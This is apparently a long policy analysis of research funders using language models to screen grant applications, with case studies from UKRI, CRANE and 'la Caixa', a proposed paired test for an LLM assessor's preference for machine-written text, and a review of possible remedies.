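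UKRI promises to keep human judgement central and to monitor the effects on equality, as the law requires. Writing without AI isn't a protected characteristic under equality law, so routine monitoring by sex, ethnicity or disability could miss a disadvantage to people who write unassisted, unless they were concentrated in one of those groups.

### What the retrospective trial can reveal

In the planned trial, UKRI and the Metascience Unit will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's original decisions. This is a safe way to start because no applicant can lose a grant as a result. UKRI doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

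The trial could show whether AI makes similar choices to people, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading when most applications are rejected. If UKRI had funded 200 of 1,000 past applications, an LLM that picked 200 at random would find about 40 of the funded ones and agree with UKRI on 68% of all decisions, mostly because both rejected the same applications. An LLM whose 200 picks included 80 of the funded applications, twice as many, would agree on 76%, while one that rejected everything would agree on 80%.

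An LLM's agreement with past decisions is also little evidence of whether it favours machine-written text. Almost everyone wrote applications without an LLM before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so older calls contain hardly any machine-written text for an LLM to favour. An LLM could match every decision from 2021 and still overrate machine-written applications in 2027.

Another difficulty is that UKRI publishes the abstracts of projects it funds. An LLM may have been trained on these abstracts, and may score those projects higher because their wording or ideas match its training data. It would then appear better at judging new applications than it is.

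If the trial includes recent applications, the researchers could look for a preference by comparing years. Here is an invented example.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's average score | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Reviewers' average score | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The LLM's scores have risen by 0.2 points relative to the reviewers' scores. If 40% of the 2025 applications are machine-written and the LLM overrates only those, it overrates them by 0.5 points on average. But the reviewers may have become stricter, perhaps because competition increased, and that would produce the same figures.

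The researchers could also use applicants' disclosures, but these would probably make the preference look too small. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants submit machine-written text but only 200 of them disclose it, and the LLM overrates all 500 applications by 0.5 points. The other 300 would be counted with the 500 applicants who wrote unassisted, so the average overrating in that comparison group would be 0.19 points. The measured preference would then be 0.31 points instead of 0.5.

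The researchers would learn more from the applications on which the LLM and UKRI disagree than from the overall agreement rate. It would be a warning sign if the applications that only the LLM would have funded were machine-written much more often than those that only UKRI funded. UKRI's announcement mentions only the comparison with past decisions, so the trial could succeed by its own measure without anyone checking for this difference.

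### The CRANE call

CRANE is a network of cybersecurity researchers led by the University of Oxford. It has £6 million from EPSRC, according to Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June 2026 it invited its members to apply for grants totalling about £580,000, enough for 11 of the maximum size.

In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that they could use AI to write their proposals. It said that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for a webinar that month, CRANE (2026) said only that it might use AI in evaluation "subject to institutional limitations".

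Applications closed on 31 July. On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them. Academics expressed dismay, and some criticised UKRI as the network's funder. On 5 October, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again.

Few applicants would have understood "initial assessment" to mean that a tool could reject them by itself. This was especially so because they had been promised that reviewers would be accountable, and no reviewer is accountable for a proposal that none of them has read. CRANE could argue that it had warned applicants that it might use AI, and the panel could still rank the proposals that remained.

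If the tool was generative, the process is also hard to reconcile with UKRI's policy, which forbids assessors from using generative AI to evaluate an application's content. CRANE had told applicants that its norms on confidentiality and process would be broadly consistent with EPSRC's practice.

CRANE's timetable may help explain why it turned to AI. It planned to announce the results on 11 September, six weeks after the deadline, about a third of UKRI's median time for targeted calls. It was recruiting reviewers from its own members, who were also the people eligible to apply. CRANE had already limited demand by allowing each member to lead only one proposal and requiring an expression of interest beforehand.

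CRANE's published criteria covered the proposal's fit with the call, research quality and novelty, the importance of the threat, deliverability, outputs, value for money and responsible research. Some of these could suit machine-written text, which tends to cover every item in a rubric. The responsible research criterion, for example, required proposals to address diversity, ethics, trusted research and security sensitivities where relevant.

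Applicants for the smallest grants had 1,500 words to address nine points, or about 170 words per point. Someone writing unassisted might reasonably spend most of the words on the method and mention the other points only briefly, and an LLM assessor might mark the proposal down for that.

But this is only a reason to test for a preference. The backlash was about the lack of human review, and nobody appears to have shown that the tool was biased against unassisted writing. To find out, someone would need to know how applicants had written their proposals and what a fair assessment of each would have been.

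The reassessment could supply the second part. If it led to 12 awards and six went to proposals that the AI had rejected, the AI would have done no better than a coin toss at keeping the best ones. That wouldn't show a preference for machine-written text, since a tool that is poor at judging cybersecurity research would make the same number of mistakes. The result would be more suspicious if most of those six applicants had written without AI, though six is too small a number to be conclusive.

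In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no outcome for the reassessment. CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December and to finish by June 2027, so the second review may leave the winners with less time unless CRANE moves the dates.

### How "la Caixa" screens applications

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has used AI for longer than CRANE has, and with more safeguards. It offers biomedical grants of up to €1 million. In 2025 it removed about a tenth of applications before full review, after two people had checked each one.

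Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Three models classify each proposal, and the system flags it only if all three place it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then look at every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to full peer review with the rest.

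The 2025 figures in the table come from a *Nature* report, as quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The 2022 figures come from a hidden trial, which did not affect applicants.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by AI | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025, people rescued 38% of the flagged applications. A single doubt was enough for a rescue, so this figure is not the models' error rate. Of the 638 applications that went to full review, 34 won grants.

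Nobody knows whether any of the 76 removed applications would have won, but the 2022 trial offers some evidence. All the proposals went through normal review that year, and one that the models and both checkers would have removed won a grant. With a success rate of about 5%, 86 proposals chosen at random would have included about four winners, so the screening was probably better than chance, though not free of mistakes.

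The human check also failed. The checkers received 13 proposals that the models had not flagged, mixed in with the others. They would have rejected one of these, and it too won a grant. Both winners that the checkers missed were unlike the projects that usually succeed in the programme. This should concern other funders, because if people and models both distrust unusual proposals, adding human checkers won't correct that error.

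Some checkers worried that they would be inclined to agree with the AI. The foundation answered that rejecting a good proposal is much worse than sending a weak one to review, so checkers should rescue a proposal whenever they are in doubt. As of 2024, rejected applicants couldn't appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard this as a major concern and recommend an appeals process.

The system uses small language models designed for biomedical text, which the foundation trains on past proposals and their review scores. Unlike a prompted LLM, these models are not given a rubric or asked for an opinion. The *Nature* report describes the training data as successful applications, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues make clear that the models, which are used to recognise weak proposals, also learn from low-scoring ones.

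A classifier of this kind has no chatbot tuning that might bias it towards chatbot prose, but it may still favour machine-written text for other reasons. In the essay study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, BERT, an early relative of the models at "la Caixa", was trained on human essays and then gave GPT essays higher scores. If fluent prose went with high scores in the foundation's older proposals, its models may have learned to treat fluency as a sign of quality. Fluency would be a less reliable sign once anyone could produce it with AI.

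Carbonell Cortés and colleagues don't report a test on machine-written proposals. The foundation checked its past evaluations for biases related to factors such as gender and geography, and found no systematic ones. It also doesn't give the models any personal information. Neither step would show how the models respond to machine-written text, which would have been almost absent from the older proposals.

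The foundation plans to retrain the models every year, which could help or harm unassisted applicants. Human reviewers score the new proposals that pass screening, so if they don't favour machine-written text, the models can learn not to favour it either. But proposals removed at screening never receive a score, and the foundation expects to treat them as further examples of weak work. If the models wrongly flag some plain or unusual writing and the checkers agree, the foundation will train the next version on those errors.

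"La Caixa" shows that a funder can use AI for triage without letting it reject applicants on its own, but its results can't be applied to a funder that prompts an LLM. They don't show how an LLM used this way would treat machine-written text, or how many of its mistakes a quick human check would catch.

### Rules at other funders

NIH is among the strictest funders. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that NIH and the Australian Research Council have prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. NIH has also banned applications that AI has substantially developed, partly because, according to 404 Media, AI had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It also introduced a limit of six applications per investigator each year.

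On paper, these rules give the most protection to people who write unassisted, because they shouldn't face an LLM assessor or compete with machine-written applications. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can impose penalties that include suspending or ending the grant. But the ban may be hard to enforce, and a wrong accusation could seriously harm someone whose own writing resembles a chatbot's.

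NSF is more lenient towards applicants, but in a December 2023 notice it prohibited reviewers from uploading proposals or review information to AI tools it had not approved. That rule mainly protects confidentiality, and would not by itself prevent NSF from approving a secure LLM that favoured machine-written text.

Confidentiality and fairness are separate issues in many funders' rules. Running a model on a funder's own computers, as in the UKRI study, can keep an application private, but the model can still overrate machine-written text. If funders relax their bans once they have secure systems, they will have solved the confidentiality problem without having checked for this bias.

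In March 2026, the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which campaigns for fairer ways of judging research, discussed AI with more than 40 representatives, mainly from funders. Most of the funders prohibited AI in scientific triage, though several used it for the administrative task of matching applications to assessors. Most also told reviewers not to put any part of an application into an AI system, while the German Research Foundation was considering guidance on how to do so safely.

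Using an LLM to match proposals with reviewers carries much less risk for unassisted applicants than using one to score proposals. An LLM only has to identify the topic to send a proposal on black holes to an astrophysicist, though it might choose a less suitable reviewer if the summary is unclear. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that use automated systems to find or assign reviewers.

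DORA's account suggests that funders largely rely on people to follow the rules. Compliance is hard to check, and AI features in ordinary office software make it hard to define what people should disclose. A funder that bans AI in reviewing may therefore still receive some AI-written reviews, without knowing which ones or what prompts produced them.

In April 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) announced that, to reduce its workload, it would make some unsuccessful applicants wait up to three years before reapplying. More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter against the plan, and the ERC backed down, according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry*. Researchers can evidently object as strongly to limits on applications as to AI triage, so funders have few popular ways to cope with rising demand.

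Outside academic research, some funders have gone further. In 2026, the Mitigation Action Facility, which supports climate projects, used an AI tool to help with the first screening of project ideas. Its staff and external experts then reviewed the ideas in more depth before inviting up to 25 teams to present theirs. This human review protects applicants more if the experts also see the ideas that the tool rated poorly.

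### The case for automation

Supporters of automation point first to the burden of the present system. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* notes that funders sometimes receive more than 100 proposals for every award, and that some applicants wait a long time to be rejected. Each rejected proposal takes up a reviewer's time as well as the applicant's. The UK science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

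Wagh and Hanna argue in *The Future of Grant-Making* that adding reviewers or extending deadlines isn't sustainable, especially for funders with few staff that need to respond quickly. Reviewers for "La Caixa" complained about the number of immature proposals, and a representative of the funder told *Nature* that good reviewers will decline if the workload is too heavy. If AI removes the weakest proposals, reviewers can spend more time on the others.

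This argument is strongest when people check what the AI removes and the checks are quick. In 2025, the foundation needed about 244 brief checks to avoid 76 full reviews, in which experts would have read the whole proposal. Some of its checkers doubted that the saving was worthwhile at that scale, though it might be for a funder with many thousands of applications.

Supporters also argue that human review is too inconsistent to serve as an ideal. Petr Knoth, who helps lead the Open University's work, says that tired reviewers often produce outcomes that resemble a lottery. Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, criticises peer review as subjective, slow and costly. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that he wants to develop a "basket" of AI-based indicators for qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact.

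The 2020 round at "la Caixa" offers evidence of the inconsistency. The average shortlisted proposal moved 3.79 places, in a list of about 12, between the written reviews and the interviews. Some of this may reflect what the panels learned by meeting the applicants, but much of it could be disagreement.

A further argument is that reviewers will use AI whatever the rules say. James Wilsdon, in RoRI's announcement of its figures on rising applications, predicts that reviewers will use the same AI agents as applicants. If so, a funder may have to choose between LLM reviews it has tested and ones it doesn't know about. An official system at least lets the funder choose the model, keep the scores and check them for a preference for machine-written text.

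UKRI could meet its targets for faster decisions on at least some calls without using an LLM to score applications. Its pilot of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%. The targets amount to cuts of 53% and 54%.

Another problem with the argument from inconsistency is that random errors affect applicants differently from a steady preference. An applicant who gets a harsh reviewer this year may get a generous one next year, so her luck should even out somewhat if she keeps applying. But if an LLM overrates machine-written text, an applicant who writes unassisted is at a disadvantage every time, and may face the same preference at any other funder that uses a similar model.

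## How a funder can test for the preference and reduce it

A funder can test whether its LLM assessor favours machine-written text by having an LLM rewrite some old applications. If rewriting raises the assessor's scores more than expert reviewers' scores, the assessor is overrating the rewritten versions. The funder can then repeat the test to see whether a remedy works, since researchers have tried most remedies only on chatbot answers or CVs.

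### A paired test

1. The funder takes a random sample of applications from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when almost everyone wrote without an LLM.
2. An LLM rewrites each application, with instructions to keep every aim, method, figure and risk and to add nothing.
3. A specialist compares the two versions and corrects any change in content.
4. Other experts score the versions without knowing who wrote them. Each expert sees only one version of any application.
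5. The LLM assessor scores both versions several times in separate sessions, using the same prompt as in a real call.
6. For each application, the funder subtracts the experts' gap between the versions from the LLM's gap. The average of these differences is the excess gap.

Suppose the LLM gives an original application 4.3 and the rewritten one 4.8, while the experts give them 4.1 and 4.2. The LLM's gap is 0.5 and the experts' is 0.1, so the excess gap for this application is 0.4. If the rewriting preserved the content, the experts should find the two versions about equally good. A small difference between the experts' scores doesn't matter, because the calculation subtracts it, but a large one suggests that the rewriting changed the content.

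Hiring experiments offer models for this design. Xu and colleagues changed only the summary of each CV and had people judge the results blind. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) added or removed qualifications in 14 CVs and asked 15 experts whether the changes had the intended effect on suitability. Average agreement was 81%, so even deliberate changes don't always have the expected effect.

Extra versions of the applications would help explain a gap. A professional editor could rewrite some of them by hand to control for polish. The editor's versions would also provide a baseline for comparing models, and adding one can change the comparison a good deal. When Roytburg and colleagues added a baseline of equally bad answers from other models, Qwen 2.5 72B went from the third-lowest self-preference on computer code to the highest. The funder should also use more than one LLM to rewrite the applications,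 since ChatGPT's plans gained far more than Claude's or DeepSeek's in the physics experiment.

The test covers only wording, but the LLMs in the physics experiment also chose the methods and timetable. If a funder expects applicants to let an LLM draft whole sections, it could add versions that an LLM writes from a short summary of each project. The experts' scores would then matter much more, because the versions would also differ in content.

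### How many applications the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, g, and on the standard deviation of the excess gap from one application to another, s:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / g)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g if there is one. If s is 0.6 and g is 0.3, n is 7.84 × 4, or 31.4, so the funder needs about 32 pairs. A more exact calculation for small samples gives 34. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

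| Standard deviation | To detect a gap of 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.85 | 63 | 142 | 567 |

A standard deviation of 0.6 is plausible for the LLM's own gap. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most groups of plans had scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6, and two versions of the same application should differ less than two unrelated ones. But the experts' gap also varies. If its standard deviation is also 0.6 and the two gaps vary independently, the excess gap has a standard deviation of 0.85 and the funder needs 63 pairs. Having more experts score each version would reduce the number of pairs needed.

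A funder can reduce noise most cheaply by scoring each version several times and averaging the results. When Thorne and colleagues had an LLM read whole proposals in one pass, its scores for the same text had a variance of 0.80 between runs. With one run per version, that noise alone would give the gap between paired versions a standard deviation of 1.26, and the funder would need about 140 pairs to detect a gap of 0.3. Averaging ten runs per version cuts the standard deviation to 0.4.

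A result near zero can still be consistent with a real preference. With 32 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so a measured gap of 0.1 is compatible with a true gap of 0.3. When scores are as bunched as Gemma's in the UKRI study, 0.3 is one standard deviation. The funder should therefore decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, and test enough pairs to rule out anything larger.

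Kucia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked how many human-marked essays it takes to show that an LLM marks too harshly or too generously. The LLMs marked most traits in the English learners' essays so harshly that five essays were enough. Llama 3.1 70B's overall marks on US school essays were off by only 0.05 points, and detecting this took 515 essays in one set and 1,460 in another.

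### Why agreement with past decisions is not enough

Older applications contain hardly any machine-written text, so an LLM can match every past decision and still favour such text. A funder can detect this preference only by changing the wording of applications and testing how the LLM's assessments change.

A trial on past applications, such as the one UKRI plans, would supply most of what a paired test needs, including applications already held in a secure system. A test with 63 pairs and three experts per version would add 378 expert reviews. Rejected applications would make a better sample than funded ones, because an LLM may have been trained on the published abstracts of funded applications. It might then score the original versions higher, which would hide some of its preference for the rewritten ones.

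### Telling the model to ignore style

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Xu and colleagues told three LLMs not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a CV, and to focus only on the quality of the content. They also tried a majority vote among each LLM and two small Llama models that had little or no preference for their own text. The table shows how strongly each LLM preferred its own summaries to human ones. The last row gives the calculated result of replacing the small models with two coin tosses.

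| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Majority vote with two coin tosses | 41% | 40% | 36% |

The instruction helped Llama a lot and the others much less. At 61%, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary in about 80 of 100 pairs.

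Warnings about specific biases have worked better on factual questions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had a misleadingly attractive feature, such as invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 91% with a warning about appeals to authority, and 84% when it instead reviewed its own verdict for bias. A warning about formatting made all three models slightly less accurate, while self-review improved results in 20 of 21 cases across the three models and seven biases.

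Some of those biases, such as a preference for confident phrasing, may also help machine-written applications. But the models could still judge the answers to those questions by correctness once they discounted the style, whereas a research proposal has no correct answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not carry over to subjective judgements, and Liu and colleagues list an instruction to ignore style as still to be tested on proposals. Such an instruction didn't stop the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues measured on essays.

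A funder can remove the advantage of visual formatting, without relying on the model to ignore it, by converting every application to the same plain layout. This takes little work. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the LLMs chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people did so 57% of the time on average. A plain layout wouldn't be enough, though, since Liu and colleagues gave all their plans a uniform format and still found a large gap.

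With an open-weight model, engineers can also alter the model's internal activations while it runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97% this way, far more than prompting did. The method was unstable when the model was right to prefer its own answer, so it could also damage good judgements. It targets self-preference, which seems to be a small part of the problem for proposals.

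### Using several models

A vote among several models removes a preference only if the models don't share it. In the CV study's majority vote, replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve any preference the large model has. The coins would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the large model, and agree the other half, making the result random. Most of the improvement from adding the small models could therefore come from diluting the large model's judgement, including its judgement of merit.

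Strong models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between answers where the better one was known. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With k judges whose errors correlate at r, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

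k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which comes to 1.4 for these three. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on tests of reading and reasoning. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better, and cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a preference that all the models share. If three models overrate machine-written applications by 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 points, their average overrates them by 0.9, and adding a similar fourth model does not remove the bias. All four AI assessors in the physics experiment favoured the machine-written plans. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but on one of their two test sets, their panel of 11 was slightly less accurate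 than the three strong models alone. A panel is most useful against a bias specific to one model, such as self-preference, and each extra model adds to the cost of assessing every application.

### Subtracting the measured gap

If a funder measures an excess gap of, say, 0.9 points, subtracting 0.9 from every application's score won't change the ranking in a grant competition. Kucia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for essays, using a small set that people have marked. It works there because every essay gets the same correction and the aim is an accurate mark.

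To help unassisted applicants, the funder would have to subtract points only from machine-written applications, which means identifying them. It would also need to know which LLM each applicant used and how much. With Opus 4.8 as the assessor in the physics experiment, a deduction of 0.9 points would leave ChatGPT's plans about 0.4 points too high and Claude's and DeepSeek's about 0.2 too low. Someone who had used an LLM only to tidy a few sentences could lose far more than she had gained.

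A funder could use a paired test to find the worst-affected criteria and then give them less weight, without having to identify which applicants used an LLM. The benefit may be limited, because the physics assessors overrated machine-written plans by more than 0.6 points on all four criteria.

### Changing what the assessor reads

The funder could hide the applicant's prose from the assessor by extracting the main claims from each application, such as the aims, the sample size and the cost of each stage, and having the assessor score that list. This should remove most of the advantage of fluent wording. It might not remove the advantage of covering more topics, since machine-written plans tend to include long lists of tools and a standard paragraph on risk, which would become extra claims. It could also hurt an applicant whose strength is how the argument fits together.

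Nobody appears to have tested the idea on grant assessment. Thorne and colleagues used an LLM to extract claims from reviews of proposals, and people then had to remove claims that were incomplete or too generic. Applications are much longer than reviews, so checking the lists could take up much of the time the LLM saves. A form that asks applicants for the same facts directly would take less time and leave them responsible for the wording.

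A funder can also have one LLM rewrite every application in the same style. Rewriting can close a gap in scores, as GPT-5-mini's revisions of student essays did. But in *Beyond the Surface*, restyling lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's self-preference only from 8.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

Restyling can also strengthen the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five LLMs choose between their own answers and another model's. Replacing two words of a judge's own wrong answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to favour it. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both were in its own style, its preference for its own wrong answers grew. With no difference in style left, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with. An LLM assessor that reads uniform prose might similarly give more weight to whether a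 project uses the methods the assessor would have suggested.

Restyling can also be unfair, because an applicant loses marks for a text she didn't write if the new version drops a qualification or garbles a method. A funder would at least have to let applicants check the new version, which takes time. Restyling is the easier of the two approaches to evaluate, because the funder can restyle both versions from the paired test in the same way and see how much of the gap remains.

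### Disclosure and detection

Asking applicants to disclose LLM use is easy, but it works only while disclosure has no consequences for them. If a funder deducted points from applicants who disclosed it, fewer would do so, and the deduction would fall on the honest ones.

Detection doesn't depend on applicants' honesty, but it makes mistakes. In the physics experiment, the human reviewers' overall accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, and on average they recognised 72% of the human writing. At that rate, if a funder received 1,000 applications and 400 were written unassisted, its reviewers would wrongly suspect 112 of those 400 applicants. A detector that was wrong about only 5% of human texts would still wrongly flag 20.

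The strongest LLMs made no mistakes, but only eight of the 32 plans were written by people. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in ten would still have a 43% chance of classifying all eight correctly. The machine-written plans were also unedited, whereas many applicants mix their own sentences with an LLM's. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the perfect score as evidence of reliable detection. Rees, quoted by Times Higher Education, says attempts to detect AI produce "a huge number of false positives".

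Falsely accusing applicants of using AI is especially harmful here because it hurts the unassisted writers the funder is trying to protect. AI-text detectors are better suited to monitoring. A funder could use them to estimate the amount of AI use in each call, then check whether the LLM's scores exceed the reviewers' by more in calls with heavier use. Mistakes about individuals would make the result less precise, but nobody would lose a grant because of them.

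### Checking every rejection

Human checks protect applicants without requiring anyone to know who used AI. How well they work depends on how often the checkers overturn the LLM's rejections. In the triage model with a bonus of one standard deviation, the LLM rejects 69 of every 100 unassisted applicants instead of 50, so the preference causes 19 extra rejections. If people rescued 38% of those 19, the share of flagged applications that "la Caixa" rescued in 2025, about 12 would still be rejected.

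People who check an LLM's assessments may also defer to them. Wagh and Hanna describe a trial of a GPT-4-based screening tool at MIT Solve, an MIT programme that supports social enterprises. Less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with the tool, while experienced ones used it more selectively. Greater consistency isn't necessarily an improvement, because reviewers also become more consistent when they all follow the same advice. The tool didn't speed up individual reviews much.

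A funder can make checkers less likely to defer to the LLM by having them decide before they see its verdict, and by mixing in enough applications that the LLM rated highly. If these make up half the pile, a checker can't assume that an application is there because it is weak. Adding that many doubles the number of checks, so this suits a system that rejects a tenth of applications better than one that rejects half.

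### Interviews and applicant reviewers

A funder can also give the written proposal less influence. Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use* lists interviews among the changes that Rees and Wilsdon recommend. In an interview, applicants have to explain their choices and answer objections, so prose they didn't write helps them less. But having three people interview each of 700 applicants for half an hour would take 1,050 hours of their time, not counting preparation. Funders therefore tend to interview only a shortlist, and an LLM that helped to draw up the shortlist would already have influenced who got an interview. Interviews can also be harder for people working in a second language.

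UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* describes how applicants review one another in a call on sustainable AI. Each team reviews six to ten applications in four weeks, and a team that misses the deadline without good reason has its own application fail. To stop applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI divides the applications into two separately ranked pools. Each team reviews only applications from the other pool, and no two teams review each other.

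The supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications, which leaves much less reason to use an LLM. Applying also takes more work, since someone who has an AI agent produce five applications may owe 40 reviews. UKRI acknowledges that this work falls hardest on early-career and part-time researchers, and allows other team members to do the reviewing. The main risk is that overworked applicants secretly have a chatbot write their reviews. Eight reviews of up to 1,500 words each can total 12,000 words. UKRI forbids this use of AI, but if it became common, the preference for machine-written text would return through untested models.

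### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts pick out the clearly strong and clearly weak applications, and the funder draws the remaining winners at random from the middle group. A few tenths of a point for style can't decide who wins in that group, so the draw protects unassisted writers where scores are closest. It doesn't help applicants whom an LLM has already placed in the bottom group, so people need to do the sorting, or at least check it.

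Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*, objects that science will suffer if funders discourage expert judgement. This is a serious objection to drawing lots among all applicants. It has less force when experts have already tried and failed to separate the applications, because noise or style would otherwise decide. A more practical worry is that a lottery favours people who submit more applications, and AI has made applications easier to write. A funder would probably have to limit the number per person.

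### Judging teams on their record

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to shift the emphasis from written proposals to the lead researcher, the team and their previous work. Times Higher Education reports that they would have AI build a profile of each candidate, including publication impact and range of methods, and check whether the record supports the claims in the application. This would help an applicant with a strong record who writes without AI, because her rivals can't use a chatbot to improve their past results.

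The usual objection is that an applicant's record partly reflects earlier funding. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a 2018 study of Dutch early-career researchers whose review scores fell just above or just below the funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study didn't find that research made possible by the first grant explained the gap, so the grant itself seems to have worked as a credential.

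According to RoRI, Rees and Wilsdon warn against concentrating money on people who have already succeeded. They suggest ring-fenced funding and standards that allow for career stage. Trattner and LaRosa answer that lower expectations for young researchers don't give them the time and money to build a record. They propose small preparation grants for good questions that aren't yet ready to compete, such as how AI-driven news affects speakers of a minor language for which no dataset exists. Funders would judge these grants by the uncertainty they would resolve.

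Profiles could also reintroduce the preference for machine-written text. An AI that reads CVs or personal statements may favour the machine-written ones, as eight of the nine LLMs did in the hiring study, though the applicant's prose hardly matters if the AI reads publication data instead. A funder that adopts profiling should run the paired test on any CVs and personal statements the AI reads.
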